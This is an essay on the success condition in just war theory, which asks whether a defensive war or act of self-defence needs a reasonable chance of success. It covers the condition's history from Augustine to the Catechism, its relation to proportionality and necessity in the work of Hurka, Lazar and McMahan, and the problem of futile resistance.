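# Reasonable prospect of success as a condition on risky defensive action

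## What the condition says and where it comes from

A country facing invasion by a far stronger neighbour has, on almost any view, a just cause for fighting back. Just war theory, the body of moral thought about when war is permissible and how armies may fight it, also requires the country to have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim. If it has no such chance, the theory appears to forbid it to fight. Writers call this the requirement of a reasonable prospect, hope or probability of success, or the success condition for short.

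Belgium was in this position on 2 August 1914, when Germany demanded free passage for its troops. In *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, McInerney recounts that the Chief of Staff told the council considering the ultimatum that the army could not halt the Germans alone. It was in the middle of a reorganisation, its field artillery was under strength and it had no heavy guns. Belgium still refused. By McInerney's account, its resistance delayed the German forces by two days, there were 5,000 civilian casualties in August alone, more than a million Belgians ended up abroad, and Germany held the country until the end of the war. Most writers on the decision think it was permissible, and some think it admirable.

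The reason for the condition is that war harms soldiers and civilians on both sides, and only achieving the just cause could justify those harms. A leader who goes to war without a reasonable chance of achieving it exposes people to harm that will probably be for nothing. McInerney holds that such harm wrongs them and that the leader is partly responsible.

### The six conditions for going to war

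The success condition belongs to a list that theorists call jus ad bellum, the set of conditions under which resorting to war is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives six conditions, and Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012), in *The Ethics of War. Part II*, give the same six:

- Just cause: the war is a response to the right kind of wrong, such as an armed attack.
- Legitimate authority: the body that wages the war has the standing to do so.
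- Right intention: that body means to achieve the just cause and is not using it as a pretext.
- Reasonable prospect of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aim.
- Proportionality: the good the war achieves outweighs the harm it causes.
- Last resort: no less harmful way of achieving the just cause is available.

A separate list, jus in bello, governs conduct during the fighting. Theorists have usually treated each of the six conditions for going to war as necessary, so a war that fails one is unjust even if it meets the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Just War Theory* describes reasonable success as necessary but not sufficient.

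"Success" in the definition means achieving the just cause. Modern theorists recognise few just causes apart from defending oneself or others, so most take success to mean stopping or reducing the current attack. How good the chance must be is harder to pin down, and the following formulations don't give a number. Paul Ramsey, a pioneer of modern just war theory, asked for a reasonable expectation of success, not an assurance (quoted in Buzar 2024, *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*). Harbour (2011), in *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion*, prefers the word "probability" to "hope" or "chance", because almost every war offers some hope and requiring only that would rule out almost no wars.

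### Liability, lesser evils, proportionality and necessity

Why harm that achieves nothing is wrong depends partly on who suffers it, and philosophers have worked this out mainly through cases of individual self-defence. People ordinarily have a right not to be injured or killed by others. Anyone who uses defensive force must therefore explain why that right does not rule out that force, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two common explanations.

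One is that the person harmed had no such right in the circumstances. A man who tries to murder a rival out of jealousy is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he lacks a right against it. If the rival kills him to survive, the rival does him no wrong and owes him no compensation, and the attacker may not fight back. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Some require that he be to blame for the unjust threat he poses. Others, including Jeff McMahan, require only that he be morally responsible for it, which on McMahan's view covers a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers. Judith Jarvis Thomson went further. On her account, even a person blown down a well by the wind, toward a victim trapped at the bottom, is about to violate the victim's right and has no right against the defensive force that would prevent it.

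The other explanation, a lesser-evil justification, applies to harming people who keep their rights. The standard illustration is the trolley case, which Thomson developed from an example of Philippa Foot's. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman who threatens nobody. If the engineer may divert the trolley, it is because saving five lives is important enough to override the workman's right. That right still carries weight, which explains why the good achieved must be much larger than the harm and why many people think the victim is owed compensation. A bystander is someone in the workman's position, who is not liable but is endangered by someone's defensive act. In war, most bystanders are civilians who live near something that an army wants to destroy.

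An attacker is liable to only so much harm. If a woman is about to slap someone for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, the victim may not stop her with a flamethrower, even if nothing else would work. The harm would be disproportionate, meaning excessive compared with the harm it averts. McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Suppose Victor can stop an attacker only with a grenade that will also injure Billy, a bystander. Narrow proportionality limits the harm to which the attacker is liable. Wide proportionality limits the harm to Billy that a lesser-evil justification can cover. The narrow limit is much higher. Victor may inflict more harm on his attacker than the attacker threatens to inflict on him, and many philosophers think a single victim may kill several members of a gang that is trying to murder him. Killing one bystander seems proportionate only if it saves a considerably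 larger number of people. Philosophers often express this difference by giving a unit of harm to a bystander more weight than the same unit of harm to a liable attacker. The total after such adjustments is called the morally weighted harm.

To judge whether a defensive act is proportionate, one compares it with letting the threat run its course. Judging whether it is necessary requires comparing it with every other available means of averting the threat, to see whether any offers a better trade-off between harm inflicted and harm averted. Necessity therefore already depends on chances of success. If killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 0.1 chance, killing looks necessary, although the milder option might have worked. If breaking the arm had a 0.7 chance, killing might well be wrong. Harm to a liable attacker counts for less here too,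 so a victim who could escape by jumping off a ledge and breaking his own arm may instead push the attacker off and break the attacker's leg.

Defenders have to make all these comparisons before they know how things will turn out, so philosophers distinguish what is permissible given all the facts from what is permissible given the agent's evidence. A homeowner who has heard that a murderer has escaped, and who finds the murderer's innocent twin at her door, may reasonably believe she is in danger when she is not. The usual way to allow for uncertainty is to use expected harm, which weights each possible harm by its probability. A strike with a one in ten chance of killing 20 civilians therefore counts as two expected deaths. The success condition makes sense only relative to evidence, since in retrospect a defence either worked or did not. Buzar repeats Harbour's example of the storm in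 1588 that greatly changed the odds against the Spanish Armada. British leaders expecting a German invasion in 1940 could not reasonably have counted on another such storm.

### From Augustine to the Catechism

The condition is a late addition to the requirements for a just war. Faraco (2025), in *Francisco Suárez, Theory of War*, finds three requirements for a lawful war in Augustine's *City of God*: a valid authority declares it, it is the only remaining way to answer an injury, and it is waged without malice. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote in *Question 40* of his *Summa Theologiae* that a just war needs the authority of the sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. Neither list requires a reasonable prospect of success.

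Cajetan, an Italian Dominican and commentator on Aquinas who died in 1534, added the condition in a strict form. He required moral certainty of victory, meaning enough assurance for a sensible person to act without further doubt. He thought a prince who began a war without it would risk bringing his state more loss than gain. He compared such a prince to a judge who sends men to arrest a criminal without making sure that the criminal cannot overpower them.

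Historians often credit the next step to Spanish theologians. Political Theology Network's *The Ethics of a Just Protracted War* reports Rob McLaughlin's view that the Dominican Francisco de Vitoria and the Jesuit Francisco Suárez introduced the condition. The texts only partly support this. In *The Second Relectio*, a 1539 lecture on the law of war, Vitoria discusses when war is just but gives no rule about the hope of victory. He does have a rule about consequences. If the King of France had a right to retake Milan, but the war would bring intolerable harm to both France and Milan, the king would have to give up his right and keep the peace. Vitoria also applies this reasoning to single operations. An army may storm a fortress even if it knows that some innocent people inside will die. But if taking the fortress would have little effect on the outcome of the war, the army may not kill many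 innocent people to reach a few guilty ones. This is close to the modern reasoning about success, but Vitoria reaches it by comparing evils.

Suárez's formal list, as Faraco sets it out, again has three items: legitimate power, a just cause, and due measure in beginning, waging and winning the war. But he discusses victory directly later in the same treatise, where he rejects Cajetan's demand for moral certainty. He argues that such certainty is hardly ever available, that waiting for it may harm the state, and that requiring it would mean a weaker ruler could never make war on a stronger one. He instead asks a ruler to be as sure of victory as circumstances allow, and to have at least an even chance. When the odds are worse than even, a ruler should almost always avoid an offensive war, but should still attempt a defensive war because it is a necessity rather than a choice.

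In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius devoted a chapter to warning against going to war rashly, even for a just cause. He advised against waging war to punish a wrong unless one was much stronger than the other side. He also held that life is worth more than liberty, which gives a people reason not to fight to the death for its freedom.

For Cajetan and Suárez, then, the condition mainly restrained rulers who had a choice. They counted a war to recover property or punish an injury already done as "offensive", even though it was not necessarily aggression, and a ruler could postpone or abandon such a war. Vitoria thought that anyone, even a private person, may wage a defensive war, and Suárez held that defensive war is always legitimate. Anyone who now says that a country under attack may not fight a losing war is applying a stricter rule than Suárez's. This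 is probably partly because theorists stopped accepting punishment and the recovery of property as just causes, which left defence as almost the only kind of war to which the condition could apply.

Two Catholic documents of the late twentieth century explicitly apply the condition to defenders. In *The Challenge of Peace*, their 1983 pastoral letter on war and nuclear weapons, the United States bishops admit that probability of success is a difficult criterion to apply. They say its purpose is to prevent an "irrational resort to force or hopeless resistance" where the outcome will clearly be disproportionate or futile, but add that defending key values against great odds may at times be a "proportionate" witness. Paragraph 2309 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church lists "serious prospects of success" among the conditions for legitimate defence by military force, with no comparable exception.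 A defender of Belgium in 1914 could have appealed to the bishops' exception, but under the Catechism he would have had to argue that the prospects were better than they looked, or that success meant something other than stopping the Germans.

International law has no equivalent condition. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" of a state that suffers an armed attack, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Lawyers add that the defence must be necessary and proportionate, but the Article does not mention the state's chances of success. A small country keeps its legal right to resist a great power even if it will probably be defeated.

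### Moral requirement or counsel of prudence

Theorists also disagree about how binding the condition is, loosely along the lines of a wider division in the field. Traditionalists, of whom Michael Walzer is the best known, start from the existing laws of war and look for moral foundations for them. They give states a strong right of national defence. Revisionists question the moral standing of states. Many of them hold that killing in war needs the same justification as killing anywhere else, and that a just war is therefore made up of justified acts by individuals defending themselves and one another.

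For revisionists of this kind, the chance of success can hardly be optional, because a killing that cannot avert a threat is not necessary to avert it, and harm to a bystander cannot be the lesser evil if it prevents no greater one. The people harmed in a hopeless war would have a complaint grounded in their own rights, whether or not the leader who ordered it acted wisely. But this argument appears to make a separate success condition redundant, since necessity and proportionality already rule out the same harms. Philosophers dispute whether it is redundant. Pruss (2022), in *The probability of success condition for a just war*, would drop the condition and keep proportionality, while McInerney's doctoral thesis of 2019 denies that the condition is redundant.

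Many traditionalists regard the condition as advice to rulers. Joustra (2024), in *Making Sense of ‘Likelihood of Succeed’ in the Just War Tradition*, calls it a prudential principle, and Alex Bellamy, a scholar of international relations, describes it as a prudential check on wars that are otherwise justifiable. On this reading, a government that leads its people into a doomed defence may show terrible judgement, but it does the invader no injustice. The idea goes back to the scholastics. Suárez distinguished offences against justice from offences against charity, the love that Christians owe their neighbours, and he thought a war without legitimate authority offended against both. The historian Gregory Reichberg, writing on Suárez, treats the fault in a long and futile war as an offence against charity.

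Calling the condition "prudential" can mislead, because the word may mean either that the condition is only good advice or that it is binding even though it takes practical judgement to apply. The Catechism uses the second sense when it leaves the evaluation to the prudential judgement of those responsible for the common good, and so does Public Discourse (2023). Leaders must assess the enemy and their own side, and competent people often reach opposite conclusions, as when many Western analysts expected Kyiv to fall in February 2022.

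Some philosophers base the condition on something specific to war. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, starts from the common view that a person may defend her own life even when she will probably fail, and defends the contrast with war, which does require a reasonable prospect of success. She grounds this requirement in assumptions about political authority. A government, unlike a person fighting for her own life, commits other people to the fight. If that is its basis, the condition is a moral requirement, but a lone victim of attack does not have to meet it.

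Buzar thinks the condition applies in full to a defensive war unless the survival of the state is at stake, in which case the government must fight whatever the odds. His example of a case where it applies is Melos, a small island that Athens ordered to join its alliance in 416 BC. The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and in help from Sparta, and the Athenians destroyed them. In Buzar's view, Melos would have lost only part of its independence in foreign affairs by submitting, so its leaders were obliged to weigh their chances and failed to do so. His exemption resembles Suárez's but is narrower, since Suárez exempted every defensive war. Buzar assumes, without trying to prove it, that a state's own survival is its paramount objective. Anyone who values a state mainly for what it does for its citizens will ask why they should die to preserve it if they could survive its loss.

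Others would drop the condition for defenders. *War* treats it as a "surmountable hurdle", since fighting against very long odds is sometimes the best option available. *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security* (2024) goes further and suggests that it may be time to abandon the principle, which its author finds especially unconvincing for states fighting defensive wars. Cases such as Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises as a difficulty for the condition, also weigh against applying it to defenders.

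The purely prudential reading explains well how Belgium and Finland could have had poor odds without acting unjustly. It does much less well with bystanders. A hopeless defence that kills civilians who have no part in the attack is imprudent, but it also wrongs those civilians, even if the defending nation gladly accepted the risk for itself. Vitoria similarly thought the assault on the fortress wrong because of the innocent people inside, and would have thought so however willing the attacking soldiers were to die.

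## Weighing the chance of success against the harm

A hopeless defence may wrong the civilians it kills simply because it achieves too little good to justify their deaths. If so, the success condition follows from proportionality and need not be a separate condition for going to war. Hurka (2005) argues for this in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*. He begins with a war that has no chance of achieving any relevant good. Its destruction serves no purpose, so the proportionality condition already forbids it. If the war has a small chance of success, its expected good is still small, and the expected harm is excessive by comparison. Hurka thinks any plausible proportionality condition must take account of probabilities in this way. A leader who applies such a condition has therefore already considered the chance of success and does not need to assess it separately.

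The argument depends on which goods and harms count, and Hurka's rule is stricter for goods. The Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, but he denies that such an economic benefit can help to justify killing anyone. The goods that count are those in the just cause and some further aims, such as deterring or disarming aggressors, that become legitimate once there is a just cause. In a later essay, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), he adds that nearly all kinds of harm count. He measures goods and harms against what would have happened without the war. If removing a dictator kills 10,000 civilians, and the dictator would otherwise have killed 100,000, the war saves a net 90,000. By the same reasoning, only the further people whom terrorists would have killed without the war in Afghanistan counted in its favour, since no war could save those who died on 11 September 2001.

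Because of those further aims, a war can be worth its harm even if it is unlikely to achieve its just cause. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain had a just cause, but few people lived there. Hurka suggests that deterring other aggressors may have done more to make the war proportionate than recovering the islands did. A country in a similar position that expected to lose, but also expected its resistance to deter other aggressors, could therefore fight a proportionate war despite poor odds of stopping the attack. Hurka can count that deterrence as success because he defines success as achieving the just cause "and other relevant benefits". Theorists who define success as stopping or reducing the attack cannot so easily treat the success condition as part of proportionality.

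McInerney, who denies that the condition is redundant, gives two reasons for it in his article on Belgium. Leaders who must meet it have to face the harms that a war will cause, and other people can use it to hold them to account if the war fails. He adds that a war can satisfy the success condition and still be disproportionate, because it would do too much harm to the victim state. These are good reasons for leaders to estimate the odds separately, but they don't show that the condition is independent. Hurka never held that good odds are enough, so a war that is likely to succeed but does too much harm is consistent with his view. A counterexample would have to be a war that is proportionate but still wrong because its chance of success is too low.

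Such a war would need a low chance of success and very high stakes. Imagine an intervention that has one chance in twenty of stopping a genocide of a million people and will kill 5,000 civilians whether or not it works. On average it saves 50,000 people, ten times as many as it kills. If the intervention is still wrong because one chance in twenty is not a reasonable prospect of success, then the success condition is independent of proportionality. If it is permissible, the example does not count against Hurka's view.

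People who would forbid the intervention on that ground are applying a fixed threshold, a minimum chance of success below which defence is wrong whatever the stakes. Suárez applied one to offensive wars when he asked for at least an even chance. The alternative is a sliding scale, on which the required chance rises with the harm the defence would inflict and falls with the harm it would avert.

### The sliding scale as a formula

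A simple inequality captures the sliding scale. A defensive act is proportionate if:

**chance of success × harm averted > k × chance of inflicting harm × harm inflicted**

The left side is the harm that the act averts on average. The right side is the harm it inflicts on average, multiplied by a weight, k, that depends on who suffers the harm and how. If k is more than 1, the harm counts for more than the same harm to the people under threat, and if k is less than 1, it counts for less. When an act endangers people of different kinds, the right side is the sum of the weighted harms to each kind. Dividing both sides by the harm that success would avert gives the lowest chance of success the act needs.

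If a strike will certainly kill 10 bystanders and may save 100 people, and k is 5 for a bystander, the chance of success must exceed 5 × 1 × 10 ÷ 100, or 0.5. If the strike had only a one in ten chance of killing the bystanders, the required chance would fall to 0.05. For a victim who can try to save her life by killing her attacker, with k at 0.05 for the attacker, the chance of success must exceed 0.05 × 1 × 1 ÷ 1, which is also 0.05. A 0.2 chance of success is therefore more than enough for killing the attacker but far too low for the strike that is certain to kill 10 bystanders. If that strike could save only 40 people, the required chance would be 1.25, so no chance of success would be high enough.

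These weights are only illustrative. Hurka denies that there is any precise exchange rate, such as 2.7 enemy lives for one of ours, but his judgements about particular trade-offs suggest how widely k would have to vary. The table lists some of these judgements from *Proportionality and Necessity*, along with the value of k that each implies, assuming that both the success and the harm are certain.

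| Who suffers the harm | Judgement | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers, once a war has begun | On standard military views, an army may kill a thousand to save one of its own soldiers | Below 0.001 |
| A country's own soldiers | A country may lose 15,000 soldiers to prevent the killing of 10,000 of its civilians | Below 0.67 |
| Enemy civilians, as a side effect | An army may kill some number of them only if it saves rather more of its own soldiers | Somewhat above 1 |
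| Enemy civilians, intentionally | Many theorists think it wrong to kill 10,000 even to save 100,000 civilians at home | At least 10 |
| An innocent person, killed directly | Killing one is permissible only to save a hundred or a thousand | About 100 to 1,000 |

The weights vary for several reasons. Hurka thinks soldiers who volunteer give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers in a war, so their deaths weigh less. Conscripts are a harder case, and he describes a "softline" view on which their deaths weigh more than those of volunteers. Killing someone also counts for more than failing to save someone, and killing intentionally counts for more than killing as a foreseen side effect. A value of 5 for bystanders is therefore one choice from a wide range, and choosing 2 or 20 would lead to quite different conclusions about the strike. Rodin (2011) gives some support for using the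 same formula throughout. In *Justifying Harm*, he argues that justifications based on liability and on the lesser evil are both forms of one proportionality relationship and share the same variables.

The chance of inflicting harm matters as much as the chance of success. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for war, but Hurka reports that most people think a military defence would have been horribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. Even a small chance of such great harm makes the expected harm very large.

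In both worked examples, people suffer the harm whether or not the defence works. If the harm occurs only when the defence succeeds, low odds may not matter. Suppose a victim's old pistol has one chance in ten of firing, and firing it would both save her and kill her attacker. The chance of saving her then equals the chance of killing the attacker, so the two cancel out, and using this pistol is no harder to justify than using a reliable one. The odds matter in war largely because an army that loses has usually killed many people by the time it surrenders.

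### Problems with adding and averaging

In some cases the formula gives the wrong answer because it adds harms together. Hurka holds that not even a million people may kill someone to stop him from tickling them, although a large enough group might be allowed to break his arm. The formula would permit the killing if the group were large enough, however little each person suffered. One could repair it by excluding harms that are trivial compared with the harm inflicted, but this would require an extra rule because changing the value of k can't exclude them.

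Adding up the harm to attackers causes the opposite problem. If k is 0.05, a victim who is certain to succeed may kill 19 attackers to save her life but not 20. Hurka thinks she may kill any number of them if she cannot survive otherwise. It is probably better to apply the formula to each attacker separately, since narrow proportionality limits what each is liable to suffer. This leaves open how a defender who has a choice should divide harm among several attackers. Tomlin, in *Distributive Justice for Aggressors*, argues that such cases raise deep questions about the necessity condition and how it relates to liability and narrow proportionality.

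Averaging over uncertain outcomes is also disputed. In *Subjective proportionality* (2019), Tomlin considers how defenders should judge proportionality when they don't know all the facts. Hurka compares expected harm with expected good, which is the natural approach and the one used in the formula. Tomlin argues that this simple calculation is flawed and begins to develop a more sophisticated one. He returns to uncertainty in his book *Violence in Proportion* (2025), which also covers the aggregation of harms and whether to continue a disproportionate course of action.

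One reason for doubt is that the average can be the same for a small, certain harm and a small chance of a grave one. The guest who spilled tomato juice may surely stop his hostess from slapping him by giving her a slight bruise. Suppose instead that he can stop her only with a device that will almost certainly leave her unhurt but has a minute chance of killing her. If the chance is small enough, her expected harm is no greater than the bruise. But if the device kills her, he will have killed someone to avoid a slap. Anyone who thinks that no slap could justify a death still has to decide whether a slap could justify a small risk of one, and using the formula takes for granted that it could.

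These are serious objections to treating the formula as a complete account of proportionality, but they do not support a fixed threshold. Success is certain in both cases, so requiring a minimum chance of success would not forbid the million people from killing the tickler or help the victim with 20 attackers.

### Lazar's definition of necessity

The formula compares a defence with doing nothing, but necessity also requires comparing it with the other available defences. Seth Lazar works out how to make this comparison in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). He starts from the simplest definition of necessity and revises it each time he finds a counterexample.

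On the simplest definition, defensive harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by inflicting less harm on the attacker. A man who can save himself by either killing his attacker or breaking her leg must break her leg. But this definition ignores harm to other people. Suppose he could stop her by shooting her in the arm or the leg, with equal harm to her, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. He should aim for the arm. Lazar argues that proportionality does not explain this, because if the man were also protecting nine other people, harming the bystander might be proportionate but would still be unnecessary. On a second definition, harm is therefore necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by inflicting a smaller amount of morally weighted harm on everyone affected.

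This definition fails in a case where a defender could press a hidden button to raise an impenetrable barrier in front of him, but doesn't know the button exists and couldn't be expected to. He shoots the attacker dead. Under the definition, the killing is unnecessary because he could have averted the threat without harming her. Lazar points out that a bullet in exactly the right place would disable almost any attacker without killing her, so on this standard lethal defence would hardly ever be permissible. On his third definition, harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence could not avert the threat by risking less morally weighted harm.

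The third definition still ignores how likely each option is to avert the threat. Suppose the defender can either disarm the attacker, breaking her rib, with a 0.5 chance of saving his life, or shoot her dead, with a 0.9 chance. Either option could avert the threat and disarming her risks less harm, so the definition requires him to disarm her. It would require the same if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of saving him, or any other chance above zero.

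An obvious repair is to require a sufficiently high chance of success, but the verdict then depends on the threshold. Lazar tries to avoid an arbitrary threshold by using proportionality to set it. On this version, the defender may choose whichever proportionate option is most likely to work, and the harm is necessary if no less harmful option would give him an equal or better chance. He may now shoot her if that has a 0.9 chance of working and disarming her has only a 0.5 chance.

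Two further cases are counterexamples to this version. In the first, disarming the attacker would break her rib and has a 0.85 chance of working, while shooting would kill her and has a 0.9 chance. The definition lets the defender kill her for the extra 0.05. In the second, he is protecting another person as well as himself, and the attacker will use a bystander as a human shield if he shoots. With two lives at stake, endangering the bystander may be proportionate, so the definition lets him shoot even if shooting is only slightly more likely to work than disarming her. Lazar thinks he should accept some additional risk to himself to spare the bystander.

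Changing "equal or better" to "similar or better" leaves the same problem at a different threshold. Suppose that chances within 0.1 of each other count as similar. If killing the attacker has a 0.90 chance of success, it is ruled out when disarming him has a 0.80 chance but not when disarming has a 0.79 chance, although a difference of 0.01 cannot matter that much. An army defending 10,000 people would also have to ignore a difference of 0.1 in its chances, even though that amounts to a thousand lives on average. Lazar rejects fixed thresholds for comparing options because they ignore some important differences and treat some trivial ones as decisive.

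His final definition does not include one. A harmful option is necessary if, compared with every less harmful alternative, the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra morally weighted harm it risks. The defender makes each comparison on the evidence that a reasonable person in his position would have.

Lazar illustrates the definition with pairs of numbers. The first number is the harm that an option risks inflicting and the second is the harm that it averts, both weighted morally and by risk. Of the options [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more, so that unit is unnecessary even on the simplest definition. Of [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second averts four more units but inflicts five more. Lazar rejects it too, because one of those five units achieves nothing. This option is also disproportionate, since it inflicts 15 units to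 avert 14. However, an option can be proportionate and still unnecessary. If the choice were between [10, 20] and [15, 24], both options would be proportionate, but the second would be unnecessary as long as the first was available.

The illustrative weights also apply when the victim could disarm the attacker instead of shooting her. If disarming her has a 0.5 chance of success, shooting saves an extra 0.4 of a life on average. Her death counts for 0.05, so shooting is necessary. If disarming her has a 0.85 chance, shooting saves only an extra 0.05 of a life, which almost exactly equals the weight of her death. Anyone who agrees with Lazar that killing her would then be wrong must give her death a weight slightly above 0.05. This also slightly raises the lowest chance of success at which a victim with no milder option may kill.

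Proportionality is one of the comparisons that necessity requires. If the defender can avoid doing any harm, then doing nothing is one of the less harmful alternatives, and an option that compares badly with it is disproportionate. Any option that is necessary in Lazar's sense is then also proportionate. An option can be necessary but disproportionate only when every available option is disproportionate. Lazar imagines a man standing on a pressure pad while someone is about to break his wrist. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is necessary in Lazar's sense, but a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar thinks the man should lift it anyway, as the lesser of two wrongs.

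A war with poor odds can therefore be wrong even when it is better than surrender. Suppose that fighting has a 0.3 chance of freeing an occupied province and will kill thousands of people, while negotiation has a 0.25 chance and will kill nobody. The war might be proportionate, but the extra 0.05 chance would have to justify all the deaths. The comparison also has to include what happens if negotiation fails. Hurka notes that an aggressor may use the time spent negotiating to strengthen its army, which would make the eventual war bloodier.

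### McMahan's trade-off interpretation

McMahan independently reached much the same view, which he sets out in *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016). He describes the traditional understanding as holding that a defensive act is unnecessary only if some alternative with at least an equal chance of success would cause less harm. In his main counterexample, ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party can either kill all ten attackers, which has a 99 per cent chance of saving all 100 people, or kill just one attacker in a way that is certain to save all 100 but will also kill two bystanders as a side effect.

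Both options seem proportionate, since all the attackers are liable to be killed and saving 100 people is a great enough good to justify two deaths as a side effect. The second option has the better chance of success and kills three people rather than ten. The traditional understanding therefore favours it and rules out the first as unnecessary. McMahan finds this perverse and thinks the third party should kill the ten attackers and accept the 1 per cent risk of failure.

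The formula gives the same result. An extra 1 per cent chance of saving 100 people saves one life on average. With weights of 5 for a bystander and 0.05 for an attacker, the second option inflicts 10.05 units of weighted harm and the first inflicts 0.5. The difference of 9.55 is far more than the one life gained. The result hardly depends on the weights. Even if a bystander's death counted for no more than the death of one of the 100, the second option would inflict an extra 1.55 units of harm to save one life on average.

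McMahan concludes that the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, allowing for the different chances of success. He calls this the trade-off interpretation. He also thinks a defender should sometimes harm a bystander rather than a liable person. If a victim can save her life either by killing a highly culpable attacker or by stopping him harmlessly but giving a bystander a painful bruise, McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander. With the same weights, a bruise one ten-thousandth as bad as death would count for 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for the attacker's death.

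To find the best trade-off, McMahan sets aside submission and treats the less harmful defence as the default. He then asks whether the more harmful defence would be a proportionate way to prevent the harm that the default would allow. Suppose a victim can kill a would-be murderer, or can stop him in a way that still lets him bruise her. Killing him instead of using the milder defence would prevent only a bruise, so it would be disproportionate. If the milder defence would let him break both her legs, killing him might well be proportionate and therefore necessary, though McMahan thinks she could also choose to accept the broken legs. Lazar likewise lets a defender choose a milder option with a lower chance of success, provided that it also compares well with the alternatives.

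McMahan raises an objection to his own method. Option A may be better than option B, and B better than option C, while C is better than A, because a consideration may matter only when A is compared with C. A defender who ruled out C after comparing it with B would then make a mistake. The formula gives each option the same score whatever it is compared with, so if such circles exist, no set of weights will get every case right. McMahan suspects that any other way of comparing several options has the same problem.

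He also distinguishes the probability that a defence will work from how much of the harm it will avert if it does. A 99 per cent chance of saving all 100 people differs from a certainty of saving 99 of them, although the formula scores them equally. Similarly, a country at war might have to choose between a risky defence of its whole territory and a safe defence of most of it. The success condition depends only on how likely the defender is to succeed, so it does not capture this difference unless "success" can include partial success.

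### A minimum chance for fighting at all

Someone who accepts all this could still insist on a minimum chance of success for using force at all. Lazar's and McMahan's cases are about choosing between defences that each have a fair chance of working, and a defender might use a sliding scale for that choice while refusing to fight below, say, a 0.1 chance. But this minimum is itself a threshold for comparing fighting with doing nothing, and it has the same defects. It would forbid a country to kill one bystander for a 0.09 chance of saving a million people. Killing one bystander for a 0.11 chance of saving 100 people would meet the minimum and, with k at 5, would also be proportionate. Lazar also rejects thresholds in *In Dubious Battle*, which deals with killing when it is uncertain whether the conditions that would make it permissible are met, and he prefers to treat the ethics of killing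 as part of a broader theory of decisions under uncertainty.

The better argument for a minimum is practical, and McInerney's point about accountability supports it. A government that wants to fight can make almost any war look proportionate by exaggerating the harm of not fighting, and under the sliding scale it then needs a lower chance of success. A fixed minimum removes that incentive to exaggerate the harm, but it also forbids some justified wars, and a government could get round it by exaggerating its chances. The minimum may still be worth having as a rule of thumb for leaders, but it does not explain why a war with poor odds is wrong.

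The sliding scale is hardest to accept at its two extremes. When the stakes are enormous, even a tiny chance of success can justify serious harm. When the chance is zero, the expected benefit is also zero, so under the scale a victim who cannot save herself may not even scratch the person who is murdering her.

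## Hopeless self-defence against a guilty attacker

The philosopher Daniel Statman argued in 2008 that it is absurd to require a victim to submit because she cannot win. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Western, killers have surrounded the shelter where Wayne is hiding, and nobody is coming to help him. He can shoot one or two of them before the others kill him, but only by a miracle would this save his life, so the necessity requirement seems to forbid it. Statman writes that such a demand "seems like a reductio of the theory" behind it, meaning that it is absurd enough to refute the theory.

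In *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, Husak (2018) describes a milder act of resistance. An aggressor is slowly killing a victim who can do nothing to stop him, delay him or discourage future attacks by anyone. She can scratch his arm, though this may provoke him to hurt her more. Both of them know all this. Husak believes that almost everyone will initially judge it permissible for her to scratch him. He admits that the case is unrealistic because real victims rarely know that they will fail, and that people who approve of the scratch may be tacitly assuming she has some small chance of success.

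If an attacker's death counts 0.05 times as much as the victim's, and a scratch is one ten-thousandth as bad as death, the sliding scale permits the victim to scratch him whenever this has more than a one in 200,000 chance of saving her. Almost any real victim could reasonably believe that her chances were that good. But Wayne would need more than a one in twenty chance of success to be permitted to kill even one of the men, so his case is the harder one for the sliding scale.

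Forbidding futile defence also has awkward consequences. Husak points out that a friend of the victim would not be allowed to help her scratch the aggressor, and might even have to restrain her for the aggressor's sake. An aggressor would also gain protection by making himself harder to stop.

In *Futile Resistance as Protest*, Flanigan (2023) reports that most philosophers reject the simplest solutions to the problem of futile defence. One is that futile defence is wrong but blameless, yet a woman who scratches her rapist doesn't seem to need an excuse. Another is that it deters future attackers, but the victim in Husak's example deters nobody. One could also add an exception for hopeless cases to the necessity requirement, but Flanigan objects that this would not explain why the harm is not gratuitous.

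### Defending honour

Statman himself argues that Wayne's defence can succeed, because the killers threaten his honour as well as his life by treating him as a mere object. Wayne cannot save his life, but he can defend his honour by fighting back, so the success condition needs no exception. Helen Frowe defends a similar view in terms of moral standing, a person's status as someone others must treat with respect. McMahan prefers to speak of affirming the victim's dignity.

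Joseph Bowen and Kimberly Ferzan object that this may permit too much. If hurting an attacker can defend a victim's honour without protecting her body, it might do so equally well a week after the attack. Frowe replies that the threat to the victim's standing lasts only as long as the physical threat. Bowen and Ferzan doubt this, and it seems possible for her standing to remain in question after the assault ends. Ferzan also wonders whether an attack on honour is anything more than the attacker's culpability.

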